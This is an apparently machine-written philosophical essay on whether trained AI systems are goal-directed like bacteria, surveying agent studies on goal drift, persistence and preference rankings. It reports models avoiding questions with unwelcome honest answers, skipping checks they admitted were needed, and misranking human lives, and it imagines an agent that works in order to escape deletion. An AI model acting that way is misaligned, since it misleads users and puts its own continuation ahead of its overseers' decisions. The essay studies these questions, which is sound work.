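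Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also assume no particular goal and ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many simple reward functions. Both methods must search a set of candidate goals. In the small grid, these were just the squares an agent could reach. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments, where it is also hard to say which goals to include.

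### Agents with a goal in the prompt

A language model is a network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when software lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. At each step the model receives a context that usually contains its standing instructions (the system prompt) and a record of what has happened so far. The goal is therefore written in plain words, and experimenters can change it by editing a sentence.

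Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result)/(result with full use of abilities − random result).

If random building produced a 15-centimetre tower and a model built a 17-centimetre one when its abilities allowed 19, GD would be 0.5. Like *P*, GD sets chance at zero. But a *P* of 1 means that every move was progress, while a GD of 1 means only that the system did as well as it could, so even a weak system can score 1. This is narrower than the broad sense of goal-directedness, which does not depend on whether a system uses its full abilities.

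The models had to stack three to five blocks into one tall tower or two equal ones. In some tasks they first had to measure the blocks' heights with a tool whose error was typically about a tenth of a block's height. Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately, then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. Most of the eight models did worse than their simulated results. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10.

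One task disturbed the model by replacing 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes adding irrelevant Wikipedia passages to the updates it received. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on GD. Another task tested persistence directly: a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more also scored higher on the other tasks.

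These scores are limited evidence. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in spring 2025 on models that newer ones have since replaced. They observed that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating an action, which can look like persistence. They also scored only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers might measure each block only once because it is fully pursuing brevity, much as the CoinRun agent misses the coin because it is good at going right.

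In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested plasticity by having a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start with the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it also picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

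Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the network's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Okasha proposes that goal-directed systems share an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. The decoding is good evidence that the network represents the end. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map, but that does not show that the map caused them. Researchers could test this by altering the goal's position in the map and seeing whether the agent heads for the new location.

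### Drifting from the goal and returning to it

An agent given a goal in a prompt is also influenced by everything else in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each goal required buying different shares. Emails and news articles then encouraged the other goal but didn't order the agent to switch. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, would have a drift score of 0.2.

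Under a brief system prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift considerably. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the first phase, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted minimally after 64. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

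The contrast between the two versions matters for persistence because an agent whose right action never changes can resist pressure by repeating what it did before. Arike and colleagues found some evidence of such repetition. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, its drift increased with the number of those messages, whereas the same amount of filler in a single message had much less effect. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. Still, steady behaviour under pressure is weak evidence of persistence unless the goal at some point requires the agent to do something different.

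Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, inheriting its record of wrong decisions and its portfolio of the wrong shares. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal within the ten steps allowed, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. In a harder version, several models invested new money correctly but did not sell the inherited shares, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full.

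Starting an agent off course tests persistence better than pressure alone, because the agent has to return to its goal. Each condition had only ten runs, and results varied a good deal between them, so the differences between models are less certain than the general finding that resisting pressure and recovering from it are separate abilities.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit. Menon and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to adopt the new goal, but by the broad definition these two models were the persistent ones. As with the coin, the score depends on which goal the researcher assumes. If the goal was profit, the two models withstood a disturbance,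 but if it was to do whatever the system prompt says, they missed a new instruction.

Agents fail in other ways on longer tasks. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026), researchers intervened while agents carried out physical tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 78.4% of the tabletop tasks and 82.5% of the indoor ones. Two Qwen models succeeded on at most 30%. They typically got about 75% of the way through the tabletop tasks and 60% through the indoor ones, and often stopped too soon. Agents were generally better at detecting that something had gone wrong than at choosing the right correction.

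According to *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents tested in a simulated survival world eventually recover from errors that produce an explicit message, often after much trial and error. They are worse at remembering the later stages of a plan when no message prompts them. *E. coli* has the first ability to the extent that its receptors detect worsening conditions, but it does not make multi-stage plans, so the second ability does not apply to it.

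### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who researches the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that the ability to carry out long tasks goes with "wanting" things in a behaviourist sense, meaning only that the system keeps steering the world towards certain states, whatever it feels, if anything. Long tasks in a complicated world meet unforeseen obstacles. A system that does not redirect its efforts towards the target after each setback will usually fail, so one that reliably succeeds must be redirecting them. He adds that the target might not be what the trainers intended, because training can instil something that merely went along with good performance, as in the small example of CoinRun.

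Part of the argument is true by definition. If wanting is getting back on course, then anything that finishes a task full of setbacks has wanted something in this sense. How many long tasks are full of setbacks is an empirical question. A system could translate a thousand-page book by treating each page as a separate job, without ever recovering from a setback. The length of a task is therefore only a rough guide to how much steering it takes. Conversely, *E. coli* keeps steering up a gradient but could not carry out any task in Soares's sense.

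The experiments give his argument moderate support. The Qwen models that stopped early, and the agents that forgot later stages of a plan, failed long tasks because they did not keep going, as he would expect. The newer models also drift less under pressure and can do much longer tasks. Menon and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the two trends could have separate causes. Everitt and colleagues found that a model's ability does not always match its goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at stacking blocks as instructed, yet did no better than other models when stacking was part of a larger task.

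The argument also doesn't establish what a successful agent is steering towards. The GPT models pursued profit for 15 steps, then switched to low emissions because the prompt had changed. If they wanted anything throughout, it was probably something like following the current instructions rather than making a profit. Soares worries about targets that do not depend on instructions. To look for those, researchers have to vary the prompt and see which targets stay the same.

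### Preferences across many prompts

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for constant tendencies by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average utility, or degree of preference, with some random variation around it. For example, if the average utilities of two outcomes differ by one unit and each has a standard deviation of one, the model predicts that the outcome with the higher average will be chosen about 76% of the time.

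They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices among three options would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate fell as models grew more capable, to below 1% for the largest. In a test with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

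Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AI "in a meaningful sense". The evidence for consistency is strong, but consistency is different from goal-directedness. A kitchen scale consistently ranks objects by weight but has no tendency to obtain heavy ones. The models' answers stay the same when the wording or order changes, but the models do not have to do anything to restore a state after such a disturbance.

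Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences affect their behaviour. They reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held out from the fitting. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other language models judged the work without seeing which outcome was on offer.

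| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models did not reliably write better for an outcome they preferred, although they clearly could do better when told to try harder. One could reply that a careful professional would also write equally well for two good causes, or that the models treated the competition as fiction. The second reply is less convincing because the models wrote worse for harmful causes. But Zhou and Ackerman had chosen those causes because training had probably discouraged them, so the drop may reflect a general reluctance to help with harm and not the model's own ranking. Their results show that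 a model's ranking of outcomes is not a good guide to what it will work for.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offer a partial reply. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. Models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Again, more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

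The choices in these experiments had real consequences, which makes them better evidence of a disposition to act than answers about parrots. But the choices were less consistent than the headline results suggest. Wang and colleagues found that several models were strongly influenced by which option came first, an effect they removed statistically before scoring. Consistency may also depend on the form of the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for different items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $50 for another should be indifferent between the second item and the first plus $20, but the models' answers did not fit any single utility function. Those estimates concern people's preferences rather than the models' own, so they do not refute Mazeika and colleagues.

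Wang and colleagues let a model have whichever task it chose, so a test with an obstacle is still missing. An experimenter could make the preferred task fail to load at first, keep the other available, and record whether the model tries again, looks for another way to reach the preferred task, or settles for the other. Trying again would be persistence, and finding another way would be means-variability. A model that always settled for the other task would have a preference but would not be pursuing anything.

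### Which part has the goal

In the results so far, what is goal-directed could be the trained weights, the agent formed by the weights and a particular context, or the whole set-up, including the software that manages memory and tools. A reasonable way to choose among them is to replace one part at a time and see whether the system still gets back on course to the same end state.

In CoinRun, the agent's goal is in the weights of the network that chooses the moves, since the critic valued something different. That network has no memory of earlier moves, and no prompt states its goal. The agent still goes right when the level is changed, but it goes for the coin if its weights are replaced with those of an agent trained on levels where the coin's position varied.

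A language model's weights cannot contain the goal of maximising a fund's profit in the same way, because a model with the same weights will pursue low emissions if the prompt tells it to. The weights give the model a general tendency to pursue whatever the prompt specifies, along with preferences that show up across many prompts, and these can conflict. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages were better at diverting agents from their assigned goals when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value, than when they bluntly demanded a change of goal.

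The goal of maximising profit therefore belongs to the weights and the context together, where the context includes the record of past actions as well as the instructions. In the handover experiments, a model with the same weights and system prompt ended up with different portfolios depending on whose history it inherited. Similarly, flatworms treated with octanol regrew a different body although their genes had not changed. In both cases, a lasting record outside what we might call the blueprint helps determine the end state. Experimenters can read and edit an agent's record directly, which they cannot yet do with a worm's.

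Sometimes even this unit is too small. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, for example because software has shortened the history. In binding drift, the goal is still there but the model loses track of which object it applies to. Persistence in the model cannot fix commitment drift, because the model no longer receives the goal and some other part of the set-up has to put it back.

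*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (2026) describes software that keeps an agent's final goal and current subgoals in an explicit list. When a subgoal begins, an action fails or circumstances change significantly, the system checks whether the current subgoal still serves the final goal and is still possible, and goes back a level if it isn't. This beat two common ways of running agents with every model and on every benchmark tested, and removing the list makes recovery worse. That is good evidence that some of the agent's persistence comes from this set-up rather than the model, but not all of it, because the models also recover to some degree without the list.

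*The Horizon Gap* (2026) similarly concludes that long tasks in general succeed or fail because of the whole pipeline, not any single component. So a success rate for GPT-5.5 strictly applies only to GPT-5.5 with a particular set of tools and way of managing its context. If the ability to finish long tasks comes partly from the software around a model, then so does wanting, in Soares's behaviourist sense.

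A system and its parts can have different goals at the same time. In *E. coli*, the receptor system restores a resting level of activity while the whole cell climbs a gradient. Likewise, a language model may have a stable preference for short tasks while the larger system it belongs to pursues a long one. But whether something counts as persistent can depend on which unit we choose. If an agent loses its goal every hour and a person has to type it in again, the agent and its software would not be persistent with respect to that goal, but the agent, its software and the person together would be.

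## Whether admitting the organisms means admitting trained AI systems

The experiments on organisms and AI systems support a simple argument, which we can call the parity argument:

1. A system is goal-directed if it reaches or returns to an end state despite disturbances and from different starting points, whatever its material.
2. Some bacteria, plants and regenerating tissues do this.
3. Some trained AI systems do this.
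4. Therefore, some trained AI systems are goal-directed in the same sense as those organisms.

The argument is valid, and a few clear cases are enough to support its claim about AI. Two such cases are the small network that headed for the goal's old location from wherever it started, and GPT-5.1, which returned to its assigned investment goal after inheriting another model's mistakes. The conclusion is also modest, since it allows for enormous differences between a bacterium and a language model and doesn't require either to want anything.

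Anyone who accepts the evidence but not the conclusion has to reject the criterion, and then either find another reason to call the bacterium goal-directed or stop calling it that.

### Guidance from surrounding fields

Daniel McShea, who helped to devise the measures *P* and *Q*, counts machines as goal-directed as readily as organisms. McShea and Babcock argue in *Elusive but everywhere* that every goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical field that guides it. A sea turtle carried off course by a current is still inside the Earth's magnetic field, which it can use to find its home beach. A torpedo likewise moves within the sound field of its target. *Field goals* (2022) applies this theory to a sunflower and to a self-driving car that follows satellite signals.

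The argument for fields is that a mechanism inside a system has no information about where the goal lies. Dung beetles roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line, steering by polarised light in the sky. Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* cites an experiment in which researchers fitted beetles with head shields that blocked their view of the sky. The beetles could no longer get away from the pile, even though their brains were intact.

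Trained AI systems fit the theory only loosely. The instructions in a language model's context act somewhat like a field, since they are present at every step, whatever the agent did at the previous one, and an agent can lose its goal when software removes them. But the text does not physically surround the model. The CoinRun agent fits less well, because its tendency to move right comes from its weights. Evidently, a mechanism can supply a direction by itself if the correct direction is always the same.

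Field theory also counts a falling rock as goal-directed, because gravity guides it downwards. McShea and Babcock accept this and reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, with the rock close to zero. The parity argument then establishes very little, since it places AI systems in a class that already includes rocks. Nagel requires a system's parts to compensate for one another, which excludes the rock but not the bacterium. A trading agent that changes its orders because its portfolio is wrong seems to meet this requirement too.

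Babcock and McShea use the word "agency" only for control by fields inside the system. They conclude that a bacterium has more agency when it is not in a food gradient, because nothing external is directing it, even though it will eventually starve. They also attribute some agency to a hurricane, because its large-scale rotation directs the eye within it. Their account therefore does not require an agent to be alive.

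McShea is more cautious about wanting. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that no chain of pure logic can end in a want, so a machine that did only logic would never want anything. In *Teleology*, a summary of his views, he gives the example of a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. It works out that the bear will eat it, but does nothing because it does not care. McShea speculates that human wants are large neural fields that direct thought and behaviour. He thinks an ordinary computer might simulate these, but that new hardware may be necessary.

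The point about logic is sound, but it is not obviously relevant to trained networks. Training left the CoinRun agent with a disposition to go right, and the agent acts on it without first having to deduce that it ought to go right. The disposition may not be a want, but the point about logic does not show that it isn't one.

### Agency as self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose a stricter standard. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. This involves three conditions, which Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, illustrate with a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient:

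- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself and marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism makes its own components, including its membrane.
- **Normativity:** the system's own activity makes some things good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the bacterium going, and a poison that damages its membrane does not.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system itself is the source of the behaviour and regulates it by those norms. A nurse's care is good for a patient, but it is not something the patient does.

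Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A model fails the first because people build and maintain it, and its own activity does not produce it. It fails the second because a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, shaped what it does. It partly fails the third because it mostly responds to prompts, although software that adds memory, planning and tools makes it more of a source of its own behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them to. That is too strong for newer agents, since GPT-5.1 corrected a portfolio it had inherited, although the goal came from its prompt.

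This conclusion concerns autonomous agency and does not contradict the parity argument. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish machine operations, which have end states, from human actions, which have purposes, and they allow the word "goal" for both. They also concede that a language model is hard to exclude if agency consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, as some philosophers of mind suppose.

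López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) do contradict it in *A Matter of Time*, because they define a goal-directed system as one that maintains or attains the organisation that keeps it viable. They argue that returning to a stable state cannot be sufficient for agency, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all do so. They list the 2009 definition among the accounts that are too permissive, and they require an agent to adjust its behaviour in anticipation of possible futures. By their definition, a language model that rebuilds a fallen tower of blocks is not goal-directed, because the tower does nothing to keep the model viable.

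### The useless attractant again

*E. coli* swimming towards MeAsp, which it cannot metabolise, is a difficult case for these accounts because swimming uses energy and reaching the MeAsp supplies none. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, whom Babcock and McShea discuss, define this kind of directed movement as a response to something with "some relevance for its self-maintenance". Taken strictly, the definition would no longer apply if an experimenter replaced a useful attractant with MeAsp, even though the cell's receptors, methyl groups and motors worked as before.

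A defender can say that the bacterium is making a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that any account of goals must leave room for error. By the flexibility criterion, which leaves less room for error than their account does, a cell that reaches the highest concentration of MeAsp has succeeded.

But we can call the behaviour a mistake only if we already know what the cell is doing. We have to test for flexible pursuit to find out that it is climbing the MeAsp gradient and would climb it again if we moved it. Self-maintenance provides a standard for whether the pursuit is good for the bacterium, but it doesn't identify what the bacterium is pursuing. The self-maintenance account fits the cell's response to oxygen better, because that response is tied to the cell's own metabolism.

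Barandiaran and Rama add a requirement about how the pursuit of a goal ends. The system should register success and move on, persist in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or give up for a reason that makes sense. A duck that leaves a decoy meets this requirement, but a bacterium has no way to leave MeAsp on the grounds that it is useless. An AI agent that stops when its tower is finished comes closer to meeting it. But Barandiaran and Rama also require a self-maintaining organisation, which today's agents lack.

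Their main example is an infant who has found a toy in one place several times and still reaches there after watching someone hide it in another. This resembles the CoinRun agent running to the place where the coin used to be. We can call the infant's reach an error because infants presumably show in other ways that they are trying to get the toy. The trainers of the standard CoinRun agent can call its run a failure, but the agent shows no other sign of pursuing the coin, so the run is not clearly a failure by any standard of its own.

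### Assigned and intrinsic goals

Another reply to the parity argument is that organisms have goals of their own, while machines have only the goals people give them. López-Díaz and Gershenson draw this contrast between a thermostat, whose purpose comes from its designer or user, and an organism, whose parts help maintain the whole that keeps them working. They treat it as one consideration among several and do not claim it separates every organism from every possible machine.

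If the contrast between organisms and trained systems is about where goals come from, it does not give the bacterium a stronger claim to having them. *E. coli* did not choose its attractants. Natural selection fixed its receptors, much as training fixed the weights of the CoinRun network. People designed the training, but nobody assigned that network the goal of going right.

The two-headed flatworms also show that an end state can come from outside a system and still be one that the system itself restores. Octanol gave them a form that natural selection presumably never favoured, yet their own tissue keeps rebuilding it.

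Selection and training differ in whom they benefit. Selection tends to preserve traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, so organisms' goals usually serve them or their offspring. Training preserves whatever scores well on the trainer's measure, and it is unclear whether anything is good for the network. This difference may matter a great deal for whether AI systems have interests. Whether they have goals is a separate question, because a soldier who holds a bridge at the cost of his life is still pursuing a goal.

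Self-maintenance theorists have a particular reason not to rest their case on history. Barandiaran and Rama ground a system's norms in its current organisation, as an alternative to theories that ground them in past selection. A bacterium that chemists assembled yesterday would therefore have the same norms as its evolved twin. By the same reasoning, it should not matter that a loss function shaped a language model, because the loss function plays no part after training. Barandiaran and Almendros's stronger argument is about the present, that a model goes on existing whatever it does.

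Goals given in prompts are the least plausibly the system's own, because a user can replace one by editing a sentence. An employee also takes on goals from an employer, but usually because of other goals, such as earning a living. A language model's closest equivalent to those other goals is its general tendency to follow instructions, which is more plausibly its own.

### Two criteria

A system can meet the self-maintenance criterion without meeting the flexible-pursuit criterion, and vice versa. Self-maintenance is therefore not just a stricter version of flexible pursuit, even though an organism has to recover from disturbances to stay alive.

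| System | Pursues an end state flexibly | Sustains itself by its own activity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes |
| Homing torpedo | Yes | No |
| Candle flame | Hardly | To some extent |
| Today's language-model agents | Some do | Hardly |

The torpedo destroys itself by reaching its target. Making it more persistent, or giving it more ways to reach the ship, would not turn it into something that makes its own parts. The flame keeps itself burning by melting the wax and drawing in air, but it does nothing to find more fuel when the wax runs out. Even organisms can pursue a goal persistently at the expense of maintaining themselves. Pacific salmon get past many obstacles on the way to their spawning grounds, and then they spawn and die. A defender of the self-maintenance criterion could say that salmon maintain their lineage rather than themselves, but that would no longer be *self*-maintenance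 in the sense applied to the single bacterium.

Anyone who calls bacteria goal-directed because they pursue an end state flexibly must also call some trained AI systems goal-directed. Someone who calls bacteria goal-directed because they sustain themselves can consistently exclude today's AI systems, but this replaces the first criterion without refuting it. The torpedo, the bacterium and the investment agent still share the flexible pursuit of an end state, and this property needs a name because it helps predict what each will do after a disturbance. It seems clearer to call it goal-directedness and to use a separate term, such as "autonomous agency", for systems that also sustain themselves.

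### Whether a machine could sustain itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde say that the organisation they require for agency is not restricted to living things, so the present difference between organisms and machines could narrow. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, describe a large "agency gap" between the two. Michael Levin co-wrote that paper, so his willingness to find cognition in many materials does not commit him to treating all such systems as equal agents.

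Solé and colleagues point out that people can copy, pause and reset an artificial system without any intrinsic loss to it. This contrast with organisms is weak, because laboratories freeze *E. coli* for years and then revive it, and the bacterium copies itself whenever it divides. The remaining difference is that an active bacterium has to keep working to stay intact, whereas a stored model stays as it is when nobody runs it.

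They also offer a formula. Let *V* measure how far a system is from losing its organisation, for example by running out of energy. Let *J*(π) be the total *V* that the system can expect over a period if it follows the policy π. They define agency as

𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|,

which measures how much the system's continued existence depends on its own way of acting.

A crude version of this compares two policies. Suppose that *V* is 1 while a system is intact and 0 afterwards, and that the period is ten days. An operator will delete the only copy of an AI agent if it has done no work by the end of the first day. *J* is 10 if the agent works and 1 if it idles, a difference of 9. A bacterium in a broth that is equally rich everywhere will survive the ten days whether or not it swims, so the difference is 0. On this measure, the threatened AI agent has more agency than the bacterium, at least for these choices.

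Solé and colleagues could object that an operator's decision is not the kind of danger they mean, but they would need to add a condition to exclude it, because the formula does not specify where the danger comes from. Using a derivative also creates a problem. If a bacterium's survival peaks at a particular tumbling rate and falls off smoothly on both sides, the derivative with respect to that rate is zero at the peak, so a perfectly tuned cell would score lower than a badly tuned one. Comparing quite different policies, as in the example, avoids this problem.

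Simple machines can already maintain themselves in a limited way. Solé and colleagues cite the homeostat, a device built by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby that changed its internal settings at random whenever it left a viable range. It kept itself stable but did not make its own parts. An AI agent that earned money to rent the computers it ran on would go further, because it would stop running if it failed to earn enough. Making and repairing those computers would be a much larger step, closer to metabolism.

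Barandiaran and Almendros also allow for self-maintenance above the level of metabolism, which they need to explain why people have goals besides staying alive. On their view, a person is partly a network of habits that sustain one another. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a river that deepens its bed as it flows, which makes the water more likely to take the same course. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, and that an identity needs a whole network of habits.

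A language model in ordinary use does not change its weights by acting, so it has no such loop. But Barandiaran and Almendros describe training methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and learns from the revisions. If a model kept learning in this way from everything it did, some of its patterns of behaviour might sustain themselves. It would then be a much better candidate for this second kind of autonomy, even without a metabolism.

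### Scepticism about agency in organisms

Some evolutionary biologists reject the comparison because they do not think "agency" refers to anything real in a bacterium. In their view, biological goal-directedness is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and psychological goal-directedness requires mental representations, which only animals with complex nervous systems have. They see no further kind of goal-directedness that yeast, ferns and mammals share, and so none that an AI system could share with them.

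These sceptics deny that persistence and plasticity are enough for goal-directedness. Multicellular organisms reach death from all sorts of starting points, and nobody thinks death is their goal. This example refutes any test based only on where systems end up, but not a test that includes persistence and Nagel's condition. If someone pulls a drowning dog out of a river, nothing in the dog makes compensating changes to put it back on course for death.

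The sceptics add, as Okasha does, that the same behaviour is compatible with many goals. This is true of behaviour in a single setting, but the experiments with the moved coin and with MeAsp show that changing the setting can rule out some goals, though more than one may remain.

Selection explains less about goal-directedness than the sceptics claim. As McShea says in *Teleology*, natural selection explains how a bacterium's equipment arose, but it does not direct the bacterium while it swims. Making selection the basis of goal-directedness also has an odd result for machines. Engineers can train a network by copying the most successful versions with small random changes and discarding the rest. Suppose this produced exactly the same weights as ordinary training. If only the process resembling natural selection could confer goals, one network would be goal-directed and the other would not,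 although they would behave identically in every situation.

The sceptics have a stronger case about agency. Once biologists know how CheA, CheY and the methyl groups work, calling *E. coli* an agent does not help them predict where it will swim. The same is true of calling a language model an agent in this richer sense, rather than in the engineers' sense of a model with tools. But finding out which state a system restores does help predict what it will do, both for a bacterium and for a network whose workings nobody yet understands in such detail.

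### Wants made of smaller wants

Someone could treat organisms and trained AI systems alike when it comes to goals but not when it comes to wants. *Desire homuncularism* develops a suggestion the philosopher Daniel Dennett made in 2017, drawing on the work of Terrence Deacon. On this view, a real desire must be made of simpler desires, in parts that themselves have something at stake. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, seems to lack such parts, and perhaps language models do too.

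The argument for it compares a typical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but the club's aims shift as members join or leave, because they come from what the members care about. The club's success is also harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a pure profit motive by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to deceive every member to fake the club's success.

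The comparison does not separate organisms from machines well. A blood transfusion replaces many of a person's cells without changing what the person wants, so in this respect a person is like the corporation. A heating system can be like the club. If it averages the settings of five thermostats at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, its target is 20. Replacing the 22-degree thermostat with one set to 17 lowers the target to 19, though no thermostat cares about anything. A change in a system's aim when its parts are replaced is therefore poor evidence that the parts have stakes.

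A little MeAsp is enough to fake success for *E. coli*. On this test, a bacterium's goal looks about as thin as AlphaGo's, while a flatworm might do better because it is made of living cells. To avoid requiring every caring part to have smaller caring parts, the proposal stops at Deacon's simplest case, in which two physical processes each help the other continue. This is a form of self-maintenance, so the proposal, like other self-maintenance accounts, must explain why mutual support should amount to caring. *Desire homuncularism* defines the requirement by what the parts do and accepts that a non-living system could in principle meet it.

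## Whether flexible pursuit amounts to desire

On the simple action-based theory of desire, a bacterium that keeps climbing a gradient wants to be higher up it. Anyone who rejects this has to say what desire requires beyond flexible pursuit. Three of the proposals from philosophers and psychologists are precise enough to apply to both organisms and AI systems. They concern how many mechanisms produce the behaviour, whether the behaviour changes when its result loses value, and whether the system has separate states for what it seeks and how things are.

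### One mechanism or many

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that it is false, not just unnecessary, to say that a thermostat set to 68 degrees wants the room at 68 and thinks that closing its switch will warm the room. The switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, and that rule covers everything the thermostat does without mentioning a goal. Bennett's unity condition requires that a single goal unite some class of a system's behaviour, because on each occasion the system did what it thought would achieve that goal. It also requires that no single mechanistic generalisation cover the same class.

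Most observers would say that a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue wants the fly. Bennett expects thoughtful people to withdraw that claim if they learn that a fairly simple causal link connects the fly's nearness and position to the tongue's movement, because they would decide that nothing more was ever involved.

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, accepts that every movement of an animal may have a complete physical cause, so he needs a reason for ever explaining behaviour by wants. His reason is that such explanations group together acts that physiology may not. An animal looking for food may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to sights, smells or sounds, and the neural causes of these acts may have nothing in common that they don't also share with the causes of acts unrelated to food. Bennett imagines a physiologist who can predict movements almost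 perfectly, and who might foresee that an animal fleeing a predator will run to a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to escape. An observer who knows only that the animal wants to escape cannot predict the movements, but can predict that it will do something to improve its chances.

Bennett attributes behaviour to a single mechanism if all the inputs are of one sensory kind and all the outputs are of one motor kind. Inputs or outputs that differ only in the values of a few parameters count as one kind, so aiming the tongue left and aiming it right belong together. "Evidence that food is near" is not a sensory kind, because a smell and a rustle can both be evidence of food. Sensory kinds depend on the animal's senses rather than ours, so if a dozen scenes look different to us but all give off the one smell the animal responds to, its inputs are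 of one kind.

Donald Davidson took Bennett's condition to mean that an animal could lose its wants because scientists discovered how it works. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett answered that if one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, there is little intuitive support for crediting the creature with wants. If many kinds of sensory clue set off the same movement, he argued, the condition already allows wants, because nothing simpler unites the clues.

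The second branch of the reply is convincing, but the first has a drawback. Suppose a paralysed patient can hear only one tone and move only one finger, and she presses a button for water when the tone sounds. She presumably wants the water, although a single mechanical rule fits everything she does. To count her as wanting it, Bennett would have to appeal to what she would do if she could move, and his condition would then concern capacities rather than actual behaviour.

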